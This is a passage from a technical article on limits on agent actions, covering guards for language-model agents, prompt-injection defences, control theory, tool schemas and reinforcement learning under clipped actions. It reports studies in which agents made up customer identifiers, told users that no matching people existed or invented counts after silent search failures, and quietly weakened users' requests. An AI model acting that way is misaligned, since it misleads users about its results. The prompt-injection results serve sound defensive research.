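Counting violations cannot reveal this. For each run, let s be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, and let v be 1 if it broke a rule and 0 if not. Then

```
violation rate          = average of v
safe success rate       = average of s · (1 − v)
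compliant failure rate  = average of (1 − s) · (1 − v)
```

The violation rate doesn't depend on s. An agent that never acts has a violation rate of 0% and, if its tasks require any action, a compliant failure rate of 100%.

The safe success rate comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. A checker that had the company's rules could send each proposed action back up to three times. It intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke rules, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. In runs with at least one rejection, the agents completed the task at most 21% of the time.

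In some of these failures, the agents did not comply. The checker was not a hard limit, because it let the action through after the third rejection, and many of the tasks that the agents completed involved made-up customer identifiers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the result as very low because nobody has replicated it. The effect of guards on task success varies a lot. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, found that its guard lowered task success by about 8 percentage points in retail but raised it slightly in airline and telecom tasks.

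### Guarded sellers in a negotiation

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, provide a cleaner example of compliant failure. They had a language-model seller negotiate with 50 simulated buyers, some of whom made very low offers, asked for private data or tried to change the seller's role. The seller opened at a price of 180 and was not allowed to go below 90, and the buyer could pay at most 120. Guards checked each of the seller's proposals before it took effect. These are some of the results with the model Qwen-plus:

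| Control | Runs with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Policy in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Guard that only blocks | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Guard that substitutes an allowed action | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

The two guards were equally good at preventing violations, but 40% of the runs with the blocking guard were compliant failures, compared with 6% of the runs with the substituting guard.

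The substitution often clipped the price, raising anything below 90 to 90. This works even though the rest of the proposal is text, because the price is a separate number with a clear range and the buyer can still decline the offer. The substituting guard also had an advantage because it had access to the buyer's maximum. The rejection messages did not disclose that figure, so a blocked seller had to guess.

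Giving the seller a second try worked about as well. In a separate comparison with the same 50 buyers, Shi and colleagues used a guard called ToolGuard and sent each rejected draft back to the seller for one revision. If the guard also rejected the revision, the seller took no action that round. The guard rejected 120 first drafts and passed 74 of the revisions. There were no violations, and 92% of runs ended in a valid deal.

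The substituting guard reached 88% in this comparison, six points lower than in the earlier runs, where it reached 94%. A difference of four points could therefore easily be chance. The gap between either method and plain blocking is much larger. A second rejection probably did little harm here because the seller could try again in the next round. It would do more harm in a task with only one chance to act.

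A valid deal can still be bad for the seller, since a sale at exactly 90 counts as a success in this study but earns the seller nothing above its minimum. With another model, GPT-5.4-mini, the substituting guard raised valid deals from 12% to 96%, but the seller's average score, which is mostly its profit, fell from 27 to 18. Some of the lost profit presumably came from deals that broke the rules. In one market, where the seller opened at 260, the share of runs that ended in a deal within the allowed price range fell from 80% without the guard to 68% with it.

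### Proceed, update or refuse

A guard can replace a price outside the allowed range with one inside it, because the range is easy to compute. It usually can't rewrite a whole plan, but it can report what is wrong and let the agent revise it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard that returns one of three decisions (proceed, update or refuse) and a written explanation for each planned action. After an update decision, the explanation goes into the agent's context, the agent revises its plan, and the guard checks it again. If the guard has not approved the plan after three checks, the run ends without executing the action.

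The update decision is mainly for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The user's task is legitimate, but the plan now includes something the attacker wants, so refusing the whole plan would stop the task as well as the attack.

Sun and colleagues combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions, placed either in the task or in the results of tool calls, and ran them with four models as agents. On average, the guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 74% to 10% and raised the share of tasks completed from 28% to 69%. The following table compares the guard with an existing one, TS-Guard, in the same framework, with Qwen3-32B as the agent and the malicious instructions in the tool results.

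| Guard | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| The guard with update decisions | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

Someone who compared only the attacks would pick TS-Guard, which leaves almost every task undone.

An update option helps only if the guard uses it well. Without the special training, the same 9-billion-parameter model in the same framework allowed 5% of attacks but completed only 26% of tasks. The trained guard completes more tasks but lets through about twice as many attacks. That higher attack rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises documents, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

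The benefit also depends on the agent. When tool results contained malicious instructions, GPT-5.1 completed 70% of tasks without a guard and 73% with one, though successful attacks fell from 27% to 11%.

Every check and every new plan adds delay, but 93% of the update decisions led to a proceed or refuse decision after one more revision, and only 2.5% reached the limit on attempts.

### Matching the enforcement to the action

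| Kind of action | Example | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities with separate effects | Heating power in two rooms | Clip each one |
| Quantities that work together | A drone's velocity | Shrink the whole action, or use a model to find the allowed action with the closest effect |
| Quantities under a shared limit | Two motors on one power supply | Project, after checking what the nearest allowed action does |
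| Control of a system that cannot wait | A vehicle approaching an obstacle | Replace with a tested fallback |
| Choice from a known list | A menu of tools | Remove the forbidden options in advance |
| Amounts that may or may not be divisible | A payment or an order | Refuse, unless part of the amount is known to be useful; then clip and report the amount |
| Text that works only as a whole | A shell command | Refuse and give the reason |
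| A legitimate plan with a forbidden part | A task with injected instructions | Ask for a revision, check it again, and refuse if it still fails |

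## Giving the planner the limit before it plans

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its planner assumes that it can brake at 10 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), or 20 metres here, so the planner starts to brake 20 metres from the wall. But the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², so the car hits the wall 1.2 seconds later at about 14 m/s.

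Every executed action was legal, so this is a compliant failure. Even if a sensor had reported the true deceleration to the planner as soon as the limit took effect, it would not have helped, because the car was already 20 metres from the wall with its brakes fully on and needed 40 metres to stop. Anti-windup can't help for the same reason. A planner that knew the limit beforehand would have started braking at 40 metres and stopped just in time.

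Feedback after an action is enough when the agent can still make up for what the limit cut off. If a bank sends only 200 of 500 dollars and reports this, the agent can often send the rest later. But a car that brakes too late can't get back the distance it has already covered. A planner therefore needs the limit in advance whenever acting too late or too weakly could make the goal impossible to reach.

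### Model predictive control

*Model predictive control* plans a sequence of actions, executes the first one, measures the new state of the system, and plans again. At each step it solves a problem of this form:

```
minimise    ℓ(x_0, u_0) + ... + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + ℓ_N(x_N)
subject to  x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)
            u_k in C_k
```

Here x_k is the state at step k of the plan, u_k is the action, and ℓ is a score to be kept low, such as the distance from a target plus the effort used. The function f is a model of the system, and N is the *horizon*, the number of steps the plan covers. C_k is the set of actions the limit allows at step k.

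For the car, C_k contains decelerations from 0 to 5 m/s². Within this range, the car hits the wall if it starts braking 20 metres away, so the planner has to start braking earlier. As with masking, the limit causes no windup as long as the planner uses the correct value.

C_k can also describe limits more complicated than a separate range for each number. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Control-Constrained DDP for Underactuated Balancing of Legged Robots*, planned the forces between a four-legged robot's feet and the ground. A foot slips if it pushes sideways too hard for the weight on it. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a foot that presses down with 100 newtons can push sideways with at most 50 along each axis. A foot in the air can't push at all, so the limits change with every step. In simulation, the robot stood still on two legs and ran at 6 metres per second.

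Giving the planner the limit doesn't help if its horizon is too short. Suppose the car's planner uses the correct braking limit of 5 m/s², but it looks only one second ahead and its objective favours keeping speed. At 20 m/s, the wall doesn't affect any one-second plan until it is 20 metres away, so the planner won't brake before then and the car again hits the wall at 14 m/s or more. The car needs four seconds to stop, so a four-second horizon would cover the whole manoeuvre.

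### Reference governors

Replacing a working controller with a predictive one means tuning and testing it all over again, and the new one may need too much computation. A *reference governor* keeps the existing controller and changes the target it receives. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey these methods. The basic version computes the target g at each step as

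g_now = g_before + κ · (r − g_before)

where r is the target that the operator wants. The governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the system would never exceed a limit if the target stayed at g_now forever. If κ is 1, the operator's target goes through unchanged. If κ is 0, the previous target stays in place.

In the heated chamber example, the heater delivers at most 1, and the integral wound up to 21 while the target was an unreachable 2. With that controller and a cold start, a constant target of g produces a constant command of g, so the governor sets κ = 0.5 and passes on a target of 1. The heater runs at full power and the chamber warms up as fast as it can, but the command never exceeds the limit and the integral settles at 1. When the operator lowers the target to 0.5, the governor passes on the new target at once, and the temperature is within 0.01 of it after 4 seconds,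 the same as with well-tuned back-calculation.

A governor can also enforce limits on the system's state, such as the speed or temperature of a jet engine. In one of Garone and colleagues' examples, a moving object has limits on its speed and acceleration. The governor slows the change of target just enough to keep both within bounds. A simple filter that smoothed every change of target would slow the object more, even when no limit was near.

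The basic method needs little computation because it searches for a single number, κ. With several targets, though, a limit on one can hold back the others because they all share the same κ. Garone and colleagues describe versions that adjust the targets separately but need more computation.

The operator should be told when a governor has changed the target. Otherwise, an operator who asked for 2 sees the chamber settle at 1 and doesn't know why.

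### Trajectory optimisation with bounded actions

*Trajectory optimisation* computes a whole movement, such as a robot's jump, by repeatedly improving a rough guess. One popular method, *differential dynamic programming* (DDP), works backwards from the last step to the first, finding the best action at each step assuming the later actions will also be the best available. It then simulates the movement forwards with the new actions, and repeats the process.

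The original method cannot limit the actions. In *Control-Limited Differential Dynamic Programming* (2014), Tassa, Mansard and Todorov compared three ways to add limits: naive clamping, squashing and a bounded solver. To see how these differ, suppose a heater has to supply 3 units of heat over two hours, and supplying a units in the first hour and b in the second costs 2a² + b². The planner works backwards from the second hour, which has to supply whatever heat is still missing, so b = 3 − a. The cheapest plan is a = 1 and b = 2. Now suppose the heater can supply at most 1.5 units per hour.

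*Naive clamping* clips the actions during the forward simulation. The second hour supplies 1.5 instead of 2, so the total is only 2.5. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the backward pass is still computed as if the second hour could supply whatever is missing, and it gives a = 1 again.

*Squashing* replaces the action with a smooth function that can't exceed the limit, such as

b = 1.5 · tanh(s / 1.5)

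and lets the planner choose any s. The limit always holds, but the function is almost flat near it. At s = 3, a small change in s changes b by only 7% as much, and at s = 6 by about 0.1%. Progress becomes very slow near the limit, which is often where the best plan lies.

A *bounded solver* includes the limit in the backward pass. It fixes b at 1.5, so the plan no longer relies on the second hour to make up for a shortfall. The first hour then has to supply the other 1.5, which is correct.

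Tassa and colleagues found that the simple methods were generally inefficient, while the bounded solver kept most of the speed of ordinary DDP. *Squash-Box Feasibility Driven Differential Dynamic Programming* (Marti-Saumell, Solà and colleagues, 2020) later improved squashing by adding a penalty that keeps s away from the flat part of the curve, and by starting with a gentle curve and sharpening it in stages. On a simulated quadcopter task, sharpening the curve in stages took 98 iterations and reached a cost of 1.17, compared with 209 iterations and a cost of 1.67 when starting with the sharp curve.

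Their method also beat both plain squashing and the bounded solver on a range of simulated robots, and only their method could plan a four-legged robot's jump. This wasn't a clean comparison of squashing with bounds, because their method used a newer version of DDP that allows physically impossible movements in its early iterations, making it less sensitive to a poor first guess. *Multi-Phase Optimal Control Problems for Efficient Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with acados* (2024) also recommends combining squashing with a penalty, so that the solver doesn't get stuck near the limit.

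### Leaving a margin

The best plan on paper often goes right up to the limit. A car that starts to brake 40 metres from the wall has no margin for error. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. If the planner assumes 4 m/s², the car starts to brake at 50 metres, and even at 4.5 m/s² it stops more than 5 metres short of the wall.

Abhijeet and Chakravorty (2026), in *Box-iLQR*, build such a margin into the optimisation. They add a cost that grows without bound as an action approaches either end of its range:

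−γ · [ log(u − u_min) + log(u_max − u) ]

The method includes a similar term for limits on the state. Optimisers commonly shrink γ to almost zero to find the exact optimum. With γ shrunk this way, the method closely matched the bounded solver of Tassa and colleagues on two standard tasks. The minimised objective values were 55.49 and 55.46 for a pendulum, and 762.45 and 762.44 for a pole balanced on a cart.

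Abhijeet and Chakravorty recommend stopping at a larger γ if the plan will control a real system. The plan's predicted objective value is then worse, but the plan leaves a margin for corrections. In their simulations with random disturbances, this removed all the observed violations of the state limits, though they don't prove that it always will. The margin is roughly γ divided by how quickly the objective would improve if the limit were looser. It is therefore smallest where loosening the limit would help most, and an engineer may want a larger γ there.

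### Declaring limits in a tool's schema

A language-model agent gets information about a tool's limits mainly from the tool's *schema*, a machine-readable description of its inputs that the harness puts in the model's context. The schema can declare a maximum, a format, or an *enum* (a complete list of accepted values). A developer can also describe a limit in an ordinary sentence. The model can read both, but a conventional program can check a call only against the declared limits.

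Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied what happens when a limit appears only in a sentence. They looked at APIs, the interfaces through which programs call online services. One of these services searches for people by seniority and company size. All four of the following calls reported success:

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
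| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not given | 160,884 |

The service accepts "vp" but not "vice_president", and requires a comma rather than a hyphen in the range. The second call's empty result makes it look as if there are no vice presidents at companies of that size. The third call is a *silent drop*: the service ignores one of the filters and runs a broader search than the agent chose. An empty result may at least raise suspicion, but 160,884 results look plausible, even though most are from companies of the wrong size.

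Li and colleagues first audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enum, and 15.2% had any limit that a program could check. Many of the others probably don't need one, since a field for a person's name can take almost any text. More tellingly, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one limit in prose that was missing from the schema. But such limits affect few parameters. For example, 0.3% of parameters had accepted values that were listed only in prose.

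### How live services handled bad values

Li and colleagues then tested live services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they compared a call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different format. If the altered call returned the same results as the call without the parameter, the service had dropped it. They scored 219 altered calls in total. Leaving out those that the service interpreted correctly, the results were:

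| Where the limit was stated | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In a form a program can check | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Li and colleagues reached all the services through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through a single interface. They disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Monid checks each call against the schema before passing it on, and its checker raised 110 of the 111 errors in the first row. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether vendors enforce their own schemas. But it shows that a checker can catch a wrong value if the schema declares the limit, and any harness could include such a checker. The audit of public API descriptions doesn't depend on Monid.

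The live tests covered only cheap, read-only calls, and the services tested weren't a random sample. The tests may also have missed some silent drops. Li and colleagues excluded 42 parameters because even a valid value didn't change the results, but some services may always ignore those parameters.

Monid's checker didn't catch every invalid parameter. When Li and colleagues sent five services a parameter that wasn't in the schema, one rejected it and four ignored it. So if an agent misspells a filter's name, the service may ignore the filter without the agent knowing.

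### How agents used the schemas and what they told users

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues gave twelve language models ordinary requests, such as finding human resources staff at US companies. None of the three parameters tested had an enum. For two of them, the description listed all the accepted values, and the models' calls failed silently in 9 of 178 attempts. The third had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which gives one of 18 accepted values, and all 88 attempts failed. When Li and colleagues put the accepted values into an enum, none of 89 attempts failed.

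This is a large effect for a small change, but a call that doesn't fail silently may still return the wrong people. Some of the requests were for engineers, and none of the department values that Li and colleagues found means engineering. A model that chooses from the list can pick a close value, such as "it", but many of the people returned may not be engineers.

The number of parameters also mattered. When the tool exposed all twenty, two models always filled in a field whose value they had no way to determine, while five others never did. Tool designers can avoid some of these mistakes by leaving out parameters that the agent doesn't need.

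Li and colleagues also let the agents read the results, try again, and answer the user. In 94 runs, the last search returned nothing because the agent had used a value that the service didn't recognise. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these runs, and never recovered. Several searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity" or "infosec", when the accepted value was "it". One dropped the filter and got 42,619,384 results.

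In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." In 12% of runs, the agent made up a number, such as "About 120,000 people". Most answers included a caveat, but telling users that the database may be incomplete doesn't tell them that the search itself was wrong. A separate language model classified the answers, so the percentages are approximate. When the search returned real results, the agents didn't claim that there were none.

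A car search service caused a different failure. It described one parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new", but it also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. The agent searched for used cars in response to all 23 requests for certified pre-owned ones. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade*, where the agent weakens its own request to fit the documented values. The service executed each search exactly as the agent sent it, so comparing the chosen and executed actions can't reveal the problem. You also need to know what the user asked for. Adding the full list of accepted values to the schema removed this failure too.

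Tool developers should therefore put the complete list of accepted values in the schema. A complete list in the description also works well, though no program can enforce it. An example introduced by "e.g." is the worst choice, unless the values follow a well-known standard. The models used the correct language codes, such as "en" and "fr", without any documentation.

### Limits that cannot be declared in advance

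Some limits depend on facts that nobody can put in a schema or a plan. The car's brakes may deliver 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 2 on ice, where the car needs 100 metres to stop. Gentle braking won't reveal the difference, because the car slows as requested until the requested braking exceeds what the road allows. A planner could always assume the road is icy, which would be safe but slow.

Software limits can depend on hidden state too. A bank may cap the daily total for an account that several people use, so the amount left depends on what the others have sent. One of the vendors in SilentProbe limited how often a client could call it, but returned the same generic error for excess calls as for bad values. An agent can't tell from that error whether to change its request or wait.

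A tool can let the agent look up the current limit before it plans, but the tool should still report what it executed, in case the limit changes between the lookup and the action.

The planner's model of a limit can also be wrong. According to Garone and colleagues, this is the usual reason a reference governor finds no acceptable target. The governor then normally keeps the previous target, and if the problem persists, it can stop updating the target.

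Getting the correct limit later doesn't always solve this. Suppose the heater has aged and now delivers at most 0.8, while the operator still wants 2 and the governor has been sending a target of 1. Even after receiving the new limit, the basic governor can choose only targets between 1 and 2, which are all too high. In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) let the governor choose a target below the previous one. If no target satisfies all the limits, their governor picks one that keeps the predicted violation small. They tested it only in simulation and don't prove that it keeps the system within its limits.

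If the planner assumes a limit that is too loose, it will eventually choose an action that the real limit cuts, and feedback can then show the mistake. If the assumed limit is too tight, the planner never tries an action that would expose the error. A governor that assumes the heater delivers at most 0.5 never commands more, and an agent that has read "used or new" never searches for certified cars. Someone has to check the assumed limit against current documentation, or deliberately try an action beyond it when this can do no harm.

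## Training an agent whose actions are clipped

An agent that learns by trial and error carries its policy from one update to the next, so the policy itself can wind up if a limit clips actions during training.

### What a policy-gradient learner receives

*Policy-gradient* methods learn by sampling. In each state, the policy gives a probability distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent draws an action and receives a reward, and the learner adjusts μ and σ to make actions with good results more probable. The ordinary estimate of the adjustment is

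average over samples of Q(s, u) · ∇ log π(u | s)

Here Q(s, u) is the expected total reward after choosing action u in state s, and ∇ log π(u | s) is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make u more probable. For the mean μ, this gradient is (u − μ)/σ². When an action above the mean gives a good result, the update therefore raises the mean, and raises it more the further u is from μ.

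A Gaussian has no bounds but a motor does, so programs commonly clip the sampled action and then compute the update as if they hadn't. Suppose the upper limit is 1, the mean is 1 and σ is 0.5. Four samples might look like this:

| Chosen action | Executed action | Ordinary factor | Clipped-action factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
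| 2.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The last three samples had the same effect and earned the same reward, but the ordinary estimate counts the sample at 2.0 ten times as much as the one at 1.1. This difference evens out over many samples but adds noise to the estimate when the batch is small.

The last column shows the remedy that Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, proposed. Inside the limits, their estimator is the same as the ordinary one. For a sample beyond the limit β, it replaces the density at that sample with the probability of the whole tail:

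```
∇ log π(u | s)         if u is inside the limits
∇ log P(u ≥ β | s)     if u is at or beyond the upper limit
```

The lower limit works the same way. The tail factor, 1.6 here, is the average of the ordinary factors over all samples beyond the limit, because

∫ π · ∇ log π du = ∫ ∇π du = ∇P = P · ∇ log P

where the integrals run from β upwards and P is the tail probability. Q is the same for all these samples, so using the average in place of each individual factor leaves the expected update unchanged. The estimator is therefore unbiased. Its variance is lower because the factor no longer varies within the tail. If the reward in the example is 1 at the limit and 0 below it, the variance of a single-sample estimate for the mean falls from 1.36 to 0.64.

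Fujita and Maeda compared the two estimators on ten simulated robot tasks, using two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. They ran each combination 50 times and scored the average reward over the whole of training. The new estimator was significantly better on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO. Noise probably matters more for PPO because it updates the policy from 64 actions at a time, while TRPO uses 5,000. In longer training, the largest gains were on a humanoid robot, at 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. In simpler tests, the advantage shrank when samples rarely fell outside the limits, and almost disappeared with batches of 100.

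The same idea works for limits that rescale an action. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies a video game in which an action is a direction. The agent samples a pair of numbers, and the program divides the pair by its length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have the same effect. The paper's estimator uses the probability density of the executed direction instead of the density of the sampled pair.

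Putting the executed action into the ordinary formula is a mistake, though. With a mean of 2 and an executed action of 1, the factor is (1 − 2)/0.25 = −4. A good result at the limit then pulls the mean down towards 1, but a bad result pushes it further above the limit, where the executed action stays the same. Using the tail probability avoids this error. This probability also doesn't depend on how far the sample was beyond the limit, so a learner that knows the limit can compute it from the executed action alone.

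### Windup of the policy mean

Suppose the best action in some state is the limit itself. With a mean of 1, half of the samples are still below the limit and earn less, so the learner raises the mean. If the reward rises by 1 for each unit of executed action, the expected pull on the mean is equal to the share of samples inside the limits. For a standard deviation of 0.5, the shares are:

| Policy mean | Samples inside the limits | Samples needed to see one |
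|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.003% | about 32,000 |

The pull weakens as the mean rises but never reverses. A large step or noise from small batches can also carry the mean far beyond the limit, where almost nothing pulls it back.

With a mean of 3, the agent executes the same action practically every time, so it has stopped exploring. Suppose the best action in that state later becomes 0.2, because the agent has learned to arrive there more slowly. The learner needs about 32,000 samples to get one below the limit, and that one will probably be only just below it. This is worse than windup in the heated chamber, where the integral fell steadily once the error changed sign, because the pull bringing the policy mean back is as weak as the pull that was left when it drifted out. A narrower policy gets stuck sooner. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a mean of 2 leaves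 only 0.003% of samples below the limit.

The clipped-action estimator reduces only the random part of the drift, because its expected update is the same as the ordinary estimator's.

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, named the problem *action windup*. They trained an agent with PPO to plan the re-entry of a simulated space shuttle, and added a penalty on the mean to the training objective. For an action scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it is about

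c · max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²

The penalty is 0.01c for a mean of 1 and 4.41c for a mean of 3. It can bring back a mean that has drifted far out because it gets steeper further from the limit, while the reward gets flatter. Like back-calculation, it corrects the carried state when it goes too far beyond the limit.

During training, the program also doubles c when the average of the squared term is more than 1.5 times a target of 0.01, and halves it when the average is below the target divided by 1.5. For a single action, the target corresponds to a mean right at the limit.

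Williams and colleagues tested the trained agents from 1,000 random starting conditions. The average return was 34.67 with the penalty and 28.65 without it. The shuttle always met its required final conditions with the penalty, but missed them 7 times without it. Without the penalty, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never came back. The size of the gain may differ on other tasks, since this was one simulated task.

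Another option is to sample actions from a distribution that can't exceed the limits, such as a *Beta distribution*. Squashing a Gaussian sample with tanh doesn't achieve much, as Williams and colleagues point out, because the input to tanh can still grow without limit. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026) used PPO to compare a Beta distribution with a clipped Gaussian on eight simulated tasks. The average return was 136 with the Beta distribution and 58 with the Gaussian when balancing a pole on a cart, and 219 and 196 respectively on a simple quadrotor task. Most of the other differences were small.

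When the best action is at the limit, a Beta distribution can reliably produce values near it only by becoming almost deterministic. With a clipped Gaussian, the agent takes exactly the limit action whenever a sample lands beyond the limit. The Gaussian is therefore convenient for tasks that need full power much of the time, as long as something keeps its mean from drifting.

### Action aliasing under a safety filter

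Action aliasing occurs when different actions produce the same result. Clipping is its simplest cause, but a filter that projects each action onto the nearest safe one also causes it. If two inputs are limited to 1 each, the filter turns both (3, 0.4) and (2, 0.4) into (1, 0.4), and turns (3, 0.6) into (1, 0.6). The learner can still find out how the second input affects the result, but it learns nothing from changes to the first while that input stays above its limit. When both inputs are above their limits, it learns nothing from changes to either, because (3, 2) and (1.5, 4) both become (1, 1).

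Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, asked whether to treat such a filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The difference matters for *actor-critic* methods, which train two functions together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic*, q, estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state, and training shifts the actor's action in the direction that increases q.

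If u is the chosen action for state x and F(x, u) is the executed action after the filter, the updates for a deterministic policy are

```
filter in the environment:   ∇π(x) · ∇q(x, u)
filter in the policy:        ∇π(x) · ∇F(x, u) · ∇q(x, F(x, u))
```

where ∇π is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and the other gradients with respect to the action.

Suppose the limit is 1, the policy chooses 2, and the best action is 0.5. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns the value of chosen actions. Choosing 1.5, 2 or 2.5 gives the same result, so an accurate critic is flat there and ∇q is zero. With the filter in the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions, and its slope at 1 correctly indicates that a smaller action would be better. But lowering the chosen action from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the executed action, so ∇F is zero, and multiplying by it removes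 that information.

Both updates are therefore zero if the critic is perfect. Real critics are approximate, and their errors can leave enough slope to learn from when the filter is in the environment. The signal always disappears when the filter is in the policy, because the program calculates ∇F exactly.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs. They also prove that the updates are identical at every step when the policy samples its actions and the critic estimates only the value of states, as in the A2C algorithm. The updates match because such a critic never takes an action as input, and the learner uses the probability of the chosen action in both designs.

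### Restoring the signal with a penalty

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w · ‖u − F(x, u)‖²

With a limit of 1 and w = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for choosing 2 and 2 for choosing 3, so the critic's estimate now rises as the action moves back towards the limit. For a single action, the slope is 2w · (F(x, u) − u), which has the same form as the back-calculation term (sat(v) − v)/Tt. A fixed penalty for every correction would lower the flat region without tilting it.

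When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't repair the update, because ∇F still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Markgraf and colleagues tested two alternatives. One adds the squared correction directly to the actor's training loss. This considers only the current step and can push the chosen action to the edge of the safe set but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict future penalties from the chosen action, which takes later corrections into account and can move the policy inside the safe set.

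These designs were tested on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's heating and electricity costs. Each combination had seven training runs. With a deterministic policy and no remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where it worked slightly worse. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

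Both remedies improved the filter-in-policy design on all four tasks. The better of the two always matched or beat the design with a penalised filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The second critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly go together. The direct loss did better at steering around obstacles, where the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set.

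The penalty also has to suit the task. On the pendulum, large values of w made performance much worse when the filter was in the environment. With A2C, all the remedies slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task. An engineer who doesn't want to tune w can reasonably start with the filter in the environment and no penalty, but needs to check that the agent learns in every run.

### Runs that stopped learning altogether

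Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron show why this check is necessary. Their filter predicts the next state with a model fitted to data, and limits how quickly the system can approach the boundary of each protected constraint. If the agent's chosen action would move the system toward a boundary too quickly, the filter executes the nearest action that wouldn't. They treated the filter as part of the environment and trained the agent with the soft actor-critic learning algorithm.

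On the two tasks with a pole on a cart, 4 of 10 training runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single executed action. The critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole action range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the actor had almost no signal to learn from.

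A penalty on corrections with w = 0.3 fixed all four runs, which then reached returns of 134 to 137 without violating a constraint. It didn't affect the runs that had already worked. With w = 1, one run recovered only partly.

This qualifies the finding that aliasing does less damage with the filter in the environment. That design relies on the critic's errors to leave a slope where the true value is flat. If aliasing covers much of the action range early in training, the critic may learn the flat region so accurately that little slope remains. An average over runs can hide the problem, so it helps to check the worst run and how much the critic's value varies with the action.

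### What to store for learning

An engineer also has to decide which action to store in the records that the learner reuses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, linked aliasing to poor performance when the filter is part of the environment.

| Action used for learning | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Works even if the limit is silent | The critic becomes flat beyond the limit |
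| Chosen, with a correction penalty | Restores a slope beyond the limit | A penalty that is too large harms the task |
| Executed | Describes correctly what the system did | The critic has no data on chosen actions beyond the limit |
| Both | Allows a penalty and a separate critic for each action | Needs more storage, and a second critic needs more computation |

The critic can be trained on executed actions, since those are the actions that caused the results. But if the actor then looks up the value of its chosen action, that action may be outside the range the critic has learned. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested this combination with the correction penalty in place. The results matched those of the chosen-action critic on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one of five runs stalled at a return of 31 and violated a protected constraint in 92% of its episodes, while none of the five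 runs with the chosen-action critic stalled. One run is weak evidence about how often this happens. The method also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to process every action used in the critic's targets.

Recording both the chosen and executed actions is safest, even if the learner uses only one, because calculating the correction penalty requires both. Records of executed actions also stay valid if the limit changes. Suppose the agent chose 3 and the limit reduced it to 1. If someone later raises the limit to 2, choosing 3 would execute 2, so the recorded result would still be correct for action 1 but not for action 3.

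Under a silent limit, the learner has the action it chose but not the action that was executed, so it can't compute a penalty on the correction. It can still learn, because the limit is part of how the environment behaves. An engineer who knows roughly where the limit is can penalize the policy mean instead.

The clipped-action estimator assumes that all samples beyond the limit earn the same reward, which is no longer true once the penalty depends on the chosen action. Fujita and Maeda solve this by using the ordinary factor for the immediate reward, including the penalty, and the tail factor for later rewards.

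### When a penalty weight winds up

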